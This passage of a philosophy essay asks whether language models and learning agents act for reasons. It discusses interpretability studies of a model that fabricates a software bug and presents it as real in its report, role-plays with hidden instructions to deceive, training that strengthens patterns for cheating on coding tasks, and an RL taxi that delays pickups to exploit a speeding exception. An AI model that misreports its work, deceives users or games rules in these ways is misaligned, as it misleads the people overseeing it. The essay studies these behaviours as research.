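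Even so, the method doesn't settle whether the model infers in Boghossian's sense. As Gurnee and colleagues note, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that three concepts are present but not how the model connects them. It can't show that the model takes the fact that the animal is a spider to support the answer 8. Someone who rejects Boghossian's condition, as Nelson does, will give much more weight to the dependence that the swaps revealed.

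### Training a model to give reasons

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues examined the link between giving reasons and acting. They took ten thousand partly finished tasks and interrupted each with a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer these questions by applying ethical principles to the task. Then they gave it new situations without interrupting it.

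In 27 of these, the model was partway through a job, had apparently failed to find a software bug and created one itself, and now had to write a progress report. Scores ran from 0 for admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, and training lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the average rose to 0.22, but suppressing them in the untrained model had no effect. In role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, training lowered a similar score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppressing such patterns raised it to 0.23.

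After the model learned what to say if someone questioned it, it behaved more honestly even when nobody did. This fits the view of Sellars's followers that learning to justify one's actions changes how one acts. But the model learned by imitating written answers, without reward, so the experiment doesn't show that reward could have the same effect. A pattern for "honest" could also make the model's reports more honest without the model treating honesty as a reason for anything.

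### How people do on similar tests

The best-known evidence of a rightward bias comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Psychologists call such sincere but mistaken explanations *confabulation*.

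In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of the model's response, committing it to the option it had not preferred. The model went on to argue for that option in 88 per cent of cases. When they started the response with a factual error, or with a preference that obviously didn't fit the person described, it argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time. The model's internal pattern for "BUT" was strongly active after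 the researchers made it choose against its own preference, so the model registered some conflict that it didn't express.

Nobody concludes from the stocking experiment that shoppers never act for reasons, and we shouldn't hold models to a stricter standard. The comparison is limited because the stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair, whereas Young's questions had right answers. Young also didn't test people. A fair comparison would give people the same questions and hints, and use the same judge to decide whether they acknowledged the professor's hint.

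Muhammad similarly objects that a demand for clean withdrawals would disqualify much ordinary conversation, because people forget what they said and cover a change of mind with vague talk of nuance. Muhammad accepts that the standard is strict. But a shopper can look at the experiment's results, admit that the position of the stockings probably swayed her, and stop insisting that her pair was better made. She can respond to a challenge even though her first explanation was wrong. Researchers could test whether a model does the same when they show it how its answers differ with and without the professor's opinion.

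### What passing the tests would show

People would draw different conclusions from the same good test result depending on whether they think reasons require a practice of justification or only function and learning.

| What the model reliably does | On a practice-based view | On a functional view |
|---|---|---|
| States what moved its answer | It can give a challenger the right claim to attack | It has access to some of its own states, which acting for a reason doesn't require |
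| Changes its answer for good arguments only | It treats a challenge as bearing on what it is entitled to claim | Its answers depend on the considerations themselves, which is the main thing |
| Draws the inferences that "ought" and "may" require | It has part of what a speaker needs to understand these words | It can process claims about norms, but no norm need guide what it does |
| Withdraws a claim and no longer relies on it | It does what scorekeepers expect of someone who has lost an entitlement | It has lasting states that new evidence can correct |

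Even a perfect record on such tests would not persuade every practice theorist. Sambrotta would say that the model conforms to good patterns of inference without grasping them as norms, and further testing could not rule that out. But a perfect record would remove one common reason for excluding models, that they can't do what participants do. The remaining objection would be about their standing, and a follower of Brandom would have to explain why people shouldn't treat such a model as bound by what it says.

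For a functionalist, whether a model acknowledges a hint matters least. On this view, an animal at a water hole can respond to reasons without being able to report them, so a model that doesn't acknowledge a hint may still have answered in light of it. The swaps between "spider" and "ant" are better evidence because they show that an internal state affects the answer. But they show only the state's current effect, and Dretske's account also requires that the state came to have that effect because of what it indicated during training.

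Gurnee and colleagues examined four training stages of a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. In the baseline, patterns for words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent at the start of responses to ordinary coding requests. They appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Rewards on coding tasks then strengthened them, and later RLHF partly weakened them. Reward therefore changed how active these patterns were but didn't create them. To establish that the patterns have a function in Dretske's sense, a researcher would have to show that reward strengthened them because of what they stood for, not merely because they accompanied code that passed the tests.

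## Learning agents that are given explicit reasons

Engineers can also build reasons into an agent directly instead of searching a trained network for them. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose giving a reinforcement learner a ranked list of reasons, which people can correct by telling the agent what it overlooked. Like Knoks and Slavkovik, they think an agent that only maximises reward can't properly justify what it does.

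### What a reward number leaves out

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. Knoks and Slavkovik use this standard example to distinguish *overall* judgements (saving the child is right) from *contributory* ones (your promise is a reason to go to dinner). The child's danger outweighs the promise without cancelling it, which is why you may feel you owe your friend an apology.

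The values in the delivery robot's table are like overall judgements. They show which turn is better, but not what counted in favour of the other turn or how strongly. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that we explain why an action is right by citing the contributory reasons for it, so they favour designs that keep those reasons separate.

One such design ranks several reward functions, one for each value. This allows for different kinds of reason, but the ranking is the same in every situation. Most philosophers think the relative importance of two considerations can change, so something that matters less than a promise today might matter more tomorrow.

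### One round with the delivery robot

Baum and colleagues use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. Its basic unit is the *default rule*, which links a fact to something the agent should do unless a stronger reason opposes it. Their example is also a delivery robot, which has to take a parcel across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and the robot may push someone in if it drives onto the bridge while they are crossing. Anyone in the water drowns unless the robot pulls them out in time.

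The robot's reward depends only on the delivery. The robot also has a *reason theory*, which consists of default rules and a ranking of them. The theory starts empty, so at first the robot drives past a drowning woman. A *moral judge*, who may be a person or a program, then objects that it should have rescued her because she was drowning. The objection contains an obligation and a fact, and the robot adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them". After the robot pushes a man off the bridge, the judge objects again, and the robot adds the rule "if someone is on the bridge, wait".

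Someone is drowning while someone else blocks the robot's way on the bridge. The robot checks whether any next step would satisfy both rules. None would, because the rescue requires driving onto the bridge, so the robot records that it can't satisfy both.

It then has to decide which rules to accept. In Horty's logic, a rule is *binding*, given the rules the robot has accepted, if it meets three conditions:

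- the fact it mentions is true;
- what it requires doesn't conflict with what the accepted rules require;
- no higher-ranked rule that applies opposes it.

A set of rules is a reasonable choice if it contains exactly the rules that are binding once the robot accepts that set.

| Rules the robot accepts | Binding rules if it has no ranking | Binding rules if rescue ranks above waiting |
|---|---|---|
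| None | Both | Rescue |
| Wait | Wait | None |
| Rescue | Rescue | Rescue |
| Both | None | None |

Without a ranking, the robot could reasonably accept either rule alone, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks waiting. A filter called a *shield* removes driving onto the bridge from its options. It can still move left, right or back, stay where it is, or pull out anyone within reach, and it takes whichever of these its learned policy selects. The judge objects that it should have rescued the person in the water because they were drowning. The robot already has this rule, so it only changes the ranking, placing rescue above waiting. The next time both facts hold, rescue is the only reasonable choice, and the shield permits only steps that lead to the rescue.

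### What a stated reason teaches

If the judge had only deducted a point for waiting, the deduction would have been consistent with many lessons, such as "never wait at bridges" or "don't wait on cloudy days". In the objection, the judge also said which fact mattered, which rules out most of these lessons. This partly answers the argument that a record of rewards never determines which pattern an agent should continue.

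The answer is only partial because the designers wrote the program that determines when the label "drowning" applies. If that program labels every swimmer as drowning, the robot will drag people out of the water against their will, even though its rule looks sensible. The designers also specify in advance which steps count as waiting or rescuing.

The robot may also learn more from an objection than the judge meant to teach. The update ranks the neglected rule above every rule the robot had just acted on. If the robot had also been following a rule to keep its lights on at dusk, the update would rank rescue above that rule too. That ranking is probably right, but the judge never compared the two rules, and keeping the lights on didn't conflict with rescue.

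A ranking also shows only which reason wins, not how strong each one is. In this logic, two lower-ranked reasons can't combine to outweigh a higher one, and the label "drowning" is the same for one person as for five. Knoks and Slavkovik's criticism of fixed rankings of values also applies here. Suppose a toddler is on the bridge and the person in the water is holding on to a rope. If the judge says the robot should have waited this time, the judge's two objections require opposite rankings. Engineers could add a label for the rope, or use another of Horty's theories, in which some reasons determine how others rank. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent objections to future research.

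### Building the robot

The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz, one of its co-authors, gives a longer treatment in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which describes a working prototype and changes the design. Dargasz distinguishes moral constraints, such as not pushing anyone off the bridge, from moral goals, such as rescuing someone. A shield enforces the constraints. To pursue a goal, the robot switches to a separate neural network trained by reinforcement learning to carry out rescues.

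A shield isn't enough for every obligation. If people who fall in can't climb out but are in no danger of drowning, the robot ought to get them out eventually. But if it always makes one more delivery first, there is never a moment when it has definitely broken this obligation, so a shield that blocks violations would never stop it.

The robot therefore still learns from reward how to rescue people, while the reason theory determines when it should. The rescue network's reward doesn't have to encode how a rescue compares with other obligations, because the ranking does that.

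Dargasz tested the prototype in simulated grids with up to three bridges and a few people, using a rule-based program as the judge. The robot learned rules from the judge's objections and acted on them, though the tests also revealed limitations. Since a programmer had written the judge's rules, the result mainly shows that a robot can learn someone's reasons from their objections. Human judges would be a harder test because they disagree with one another and are sometimes inconsistent.

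### Pinocchio and his conscience

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) keeps the reasons outside the learner. The learner corresponds to Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and a separate program corresponds to Jiminy Cricket, his conscience. This program contains *avatars*, which are models of the people and organisations with an interest in what the agent does.

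For example, a norm forbids a self-driving taxi to stop on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi. The avatar for law enforcement replies that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exception, so the norm applies. The taxi then receives a violation signal of −1 if it stops on the road and 0 otherwise.

The taxi learns to forecast violations separately from reward, and uses expected reward only to choose among the actions with the fewest expected violations.

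| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road for the passenger | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |

Forecasting violations has an advantage over a shield that only checks whether the next step is legal. Alcaraz points out that a legal step can lead to a situation in which every option breaks a norm, and that an agent can avoid such situations if it has learned to expect them.

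Alcaraz tested the design on a 10-by-10 grid, with 2,000,000 learning steps. In the basic version, the trained taxi earned 77 points, and the most it could have earned without a violation was 79.

Engineers can remove the avatars after training, which protects the stakeholders' private information, and reconnect them after an accident to help investigators. Without the avatars, the trained taxi no longer has access to their arguments. In the simulation, its inputs include its position, the approximate time and whether it has a passenger, but not the distance to the nearest parking space. The avatars objected to stopping on certain squares because there was parking nearby, but the taxi learned only to avoid those squares. If the city closed the car park, the taxi would go on avoiding them until it had further training.

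The taxi can still respond to some changes in the rules. In one version, a human operator could make the speed limit apply even when an exception would normally lift it. The taxi's input included whether the operator had done this, and the taxi learned to comply. So a policy that no longer learns can partly meet Stout's requirement that a rational agent act differently when the rules are different, if its input includes which rules apply. But an operator can't add a new norm this way, because the taxi wouldn't have learned what the norm required.

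### Making the exception come true

In another version, the taxi was penalized for waiting only after it had picked up a passenger. The avatars allowed speeding when the taxi was late, and they counted it as late if it had a passenger in the evening. The taxi learned to wait until evening before picking up its passenger, so that it could speed without a violation. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*.

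Someone who understood why lateness can excuse speeding would see that making yourself late on purpose doesn't excuse it. The taxi's training only gave it information about when the signal was −1, not about why the exception existed.

Alcaraz tries to prevent norm avoidance by holding an agent responsible for an exception if it acted in a way that made the exception more likely than it had to be. The agent then tries to avoid benefiting from exceptions it has created. In six hand-made test cases with at most nine states each, an agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly once, while three increasingly elaborate versions of the remedy succeeded in four, five and all six cases. Correct behaviour was defined by Alcaraz's own criteria. Even when the remedy works, the designer, rather than the agent, has recognised what is wrong with being late on purpose.

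### Who has the reasons

Baum and colleagues attribute reasons to the robot. They call an action *internally justified* if the agent's own reasons favour it overall, and *externally justified* if the reasons that actually exist do. Dargasz more cautiously says that artificial agents lack genuine motives in the human sense, although the design ensures that they consistently act on the obligations they derive.

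The part of the robot that learns to deliver parcels probably doesn't have the moral reasons. When the robot waits at the bridge, the shield has removed one of its options, and the delivery policy chooses among the rest. Similarly, a drunk man whose friends have hidden his car keys doesn't drive, but the danger of drunk driving is his friends' reason rather than his.

The reason module uses the fact that someone is drowning, but without the rest of the robot it could only print a list of obligations. The designers have reasons for building the robot as they did, but they need not have the reasons it acts on. For example, a judge could teach the robot to slow down for guide dogs even if no designer had thought of that rule, as long as the robot had a label for guide dogs.

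A functionalist can attribute the reasons to the robot as a whole, just as we attribute a reason for pressing a lever to a rat and not to its eyes, memory or muscles. The robot's internal label correlates with people drowning, and the robot learned to respond to the label with a rescue because a judge objected when somebody was drowning. This comes close to Dretske's conditions for a belief that explains behaviour. Butlin would add that learning from objections doesn't by itself make something an agent, since it isn't learning from where actions lead. On his view, the networks that learn to deliver and to rescue would make the robot an agent. The case for attributing the avatars' reasons to the Pinocchio taxi is weaker, because the taxi learned from their verdicts but responds to its position on the grid rather than to the nearby parking.

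An inferentialist would ask whether correction by stated reasons is already a small practice of justification. It resembles one more than RLHF does. The judge says what the robot should have done and why, the robot changes its rules in response, and a simple program could later report which fact led to a rescue. But the robot can't defend what it did. If the judge mistakes a swimmer for someone drowning, the robot can't reply that she is only swimming, whereas Ann could answer Ben by saying that she had heard the customer's voice. The robot's label "drowning" may also be linked only to an obligation to rescue. Engineers could add background knowledge, such as that a drowning person is in the water, but the label would need many such links to work like the word.

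The Pinocchio avatars exchange objections and replies. A norm stands until an exception defeats it, and stands again if something defeats the exception, much as Ann's claim stands until Ben challenges it. But someone decided in advance which arguments defeat which, and no avatar ever withdraws a claim. The taxi takes no part in the exchange and receives only the −1 or 0.

Engineers could combine the two designs and let the robot answer its judge. If the judge's objection about the toddler would reverse the robot's ranking, the robot could keep the ranking, point out that the judge previously put rescue first, and ask what was different this time. The judge would have to mention the rope or take back one of the objections. The robot would then be keeping score on the judge, though only about bridges and rescues. A follower of Brandom might accept this as the beginning of a practice of justification,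 if the judge owed the robot an answer and wasn't just debugging it. A functionalist would say that the robot already had a reason when it drove onto the bridge to save someone, and that asking the question would help it find out whether the reason was good.
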